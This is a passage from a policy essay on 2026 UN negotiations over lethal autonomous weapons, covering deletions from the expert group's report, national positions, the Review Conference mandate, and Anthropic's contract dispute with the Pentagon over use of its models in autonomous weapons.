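Human Rights Watch (2026), which followed the talks and supports a treaty, reported the deletions. The evidence for the mission parameters is Türkiye's statement in a United Nations transcript of the last open session before adoption. Türkiye accepted paragraph 36D on the understanding that it permits autonomous functions within parameters a human has already authorised, which implies that the paragraph restricted changes to those parameters.

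The force limits and the deactivation measure probably survived in some form. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair, told delegates a week later that the report specifies how people are to exercise control and lists relevant measures, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. But neither he nor Human Rights Watch said which measures it lists, and a delegation could have weakened one without removing it.

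Dropping design and development from the rules' scope is the most damaging known change for governability. Engineers have to build in a receiver for stop orders, an engagement counter or a separate monitor before anyone uses the weapon. A rule that applies only to use lets manufacturers leave these out, and an army at war will not send its drones back to have them added.

Human Rights Watch also reports that the group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. None of these words was in the December draft, so negotiators must have added them in 2026 and removed them at the end. According to Tan's account of the *Washington Post* report, a provision for people to review targets identified by AI before a strike was also dropped late in the negotiations.

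According to that account, American and Russian diplomats pressed for the deletions on the last day, in a closed meeting after the cameras were off and civil-society observers had left. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, to three years' work. It still joined the consensus and called the result a solid basis for negotiation.

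### A definition based on what a weapon can do

The report contains the group's first agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Before the report was adopted, In den Bosch said on the record that he reads the test as what a system "is capable of", not what it was designed to do. A weapon is not choosing its target when it attacks a particular formation of tanks that a person has picked out, but a system falls within the description if a person has named only a class of objects and the system decides which of them to attack. The fifty drones therefore count as autonomous under both the Geneva description and the Pentagon's.

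The two approaches differ on weapons that could choose their own targets but normally don't. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril says it can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. Under the chair's reading, such a drone is an autonomous weapon if it is capable of selecting and engaging targets alone. The Pentagon's exemption depends on whether the drone has a mode in which it is intended to do so. A test based on capability is harder to evade, because an army can quickly change its intentions. But it also puts many drones that people control under the same rules as those that choose and attack targets alone, which gives armies less reason to keep a person involved in the decision.

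### Who wants a treaty

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, or about 55 per cent of the parties with a vote. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 66 supporting parties.

They argue that time is short and existing law is unclear. Austria said that without common rules, each state will interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion would not settle what ten years of talks had left open. In den Bosch told Reuters (2026) in March that technology will overtake governments if they wait. Existing law prohibits attacks on civilians, but it doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to stop a drone, or what a drone should do when it loses contact. The convention's rules on mines show that states can agree on mechanisms in that much detail.

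Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. At the preparatory meeting, its delegation argued that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that such weapons can reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control is an important way to ensure compliance with the law, but would let each state decide what form that control takes. It wanted the expert group to continue as a forum for discussion.

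The United States also considers existing law sufficient. Le Poidevin, writing for Reuters during the September session, quotes a senior diplomat who thought the American position had hardened over six months and that Washington preferred something closer to guidelines than to a treaty. The United States also changed its vote at the UN General Assembly, supporting a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposing a similar one the next year, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. It said the later resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

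There are substantive arguments for this position. Existing law already prohibits using a drone near a school if it can't distinguish the school from a radar. A detailed treaty could also tie the law to today's technology, and it would constrain states that keep their promises more than states that don't. But the United States also resisted looser terms such as "predictability" and "reliability". Those terms would not have tied the law to any particular technology, and reliability is one of the Pentagon's own five principles.

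American negotiators proposed "good faith human judgement and care" as the standard for human involvement. The phrase fits the law of war, but it concerns a person's state of mind, not what the weapon can do. A battery commander who honestly trusts the label "air-defence radar, 96 per cent" has acted in good faith, even if the drone has no working recall function and the radar belongs to an airport. A standard based on "control" would at least address whether anyone could have stopped the drone.

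China's short statement at the preparatory meeting welcomed the report, supported the continued development of rules under the convention and asked for a mandate that all parties could accept. China's position is more open to new rules than Russia's, but it doesn't commit China to a binding treaty. Insisting on consensus also lets China support progress in public while others block it.

Türkiye, which makes armed drones, joined the consensus on the report with reservations. It stated for the record that the report creates no new obligations, doesn't require constant human control and should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The report therefore has unanimous support partly because states can back it while disagreeing about its purpose.

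### "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"

On 21 November 2026 the convention's Review Conference agreed that work should continue to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Each part of the phrase is a compromise. "Elaborate" goes further than the discussion forum Russia had asked for, since it implies drafting a text. "Instrument" could mean a binding protocol like the one on mines, or a set of guidelines. "By consensus" leaves every party with a veto, so the 70 that want to negotiate can't outvote those that don't.

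For now, a weak text that the main users of these weapons have accepted is probably more useful than a strong one they would ignore, provided the next round restores the duty to build controls into the design. Supporters could take the September report elsewhere and write a treaty among willing states, as they did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which would produce clearer rules sooner. But Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out, and a limit on autonomous drones that doesn't bind Russia would do little for people in Zaporizhzhia.

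### May a supplier refuse?

In early 2026, with no treaty and a directive under revision, some of the firmest limits on military AI were in a company's contract. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to change its contract, and the company refused.

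Anthropic's argument was that AI is not yet reliable enough to operate weapons, and that no law covers how a government may use it for mass surveillance. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, answered that the armed forces might come to depend on a model and then find, in an urgent situation, that "we're prevented from using it". (Michael's office also provides one of the three signatures that an autonomous weapon needs before development.)

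In February and March, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on the armed forces. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco provisionally blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

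The June memorandum then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. The government must ensure, through contracts or by other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without official knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year each but must report every one to the White House.

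### The power to stop, freeze and roll back

There is a good argument that the state should hold this power. An army answers to a government and, through it, to voters, while a company answers mainly to its owners. A supplier that switched off the battery's planning program mid-mission would endanger the pilots following the drones. A single break-in at the supplier could also let an enemy use its remote switch to disable every unit that used the model.

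A more ordinary danger is that an unannounced update can invalidate the military's tests. The military needs to be able to freeze the software at the version it tested and return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. Someone in the military must also be able to stop the software immediately, without calling the company first.

A contract clause can't provide any of this if the model runs on the supplier's own computers. A government that is cut off can sue, but suing won't restore its access. To keep the software running, it needs a copy of the model on machines it controls, the keys that authorise updates, and staff who can run and update the model. Otherwise, the length of the outage depends on how quickly it can replace the supplier. If a company gives 30 days' notice and testing a rival's model takes 90 days, the battery has no approved planning program for 60 days. Buying from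 several suppliers, as the memorandum instructs, would shorten that gap, and so would testing a replacement in advance.

The same policy also creates a risk, because the supplier may be the first to discover a serious fault but can't correct a model in military use without approval. Another customer might report, for example, that the model confuses civilian and military radars. The contract should therefore oblige the company to warn a named officer at once, day or night, and that officer needs the authority to halt the software within minutes. This would keep the off-switch under state control while letting the supplier, which understands the fault, ask for it to be used.

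None of this settles whether a supplier may limit what the armed forces do with its model. Control over the software is different from permission to use it for a given purpose. A government could hold the only off-switch for Claude and still have agreed not to put it in an autonomous weapon. Michael's fear of losing access in an emergency is a strong objection to letting a company withdraw its model without warning. It is a much weaker objection to a limit both sides signed before the work began, because the armed forces know about it and can buy another model for the excluded task.

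The memorandum leaves open whether a model's trained refusal to select people as targets counts as the capability to "prevent use" of the system. If it does, a company could lose its contract over almost any built-in refusal. A narrower reading covers only interference with the product after delivery, so a company could still sell a restricted model as long as the government knew about the restrictions. The narrower reading meets the military need for dependable software and would let cautious companies keep supplying the armed forces.

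"Any lawful use" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the law of war doesn't require a drone to have a recall signal, a cap on its engagements or a monitor that can overrule its planner. In the United States, any such requirements would come from the directive, which the department that demands "any lawful use" is rewriting.

Even so, suppliers are poorly placed to set the rules. Anthropic's limits bound only its own models, and a competitor can accept the terms Anthropic refused. A company also can't easily see how its software is used on a classified network, so it may never learn of a breach. The Senate committee's draft would deal with both problems, because its requirement for a means of intervention or termination would apply to a weapon regardless of who supplied the software.
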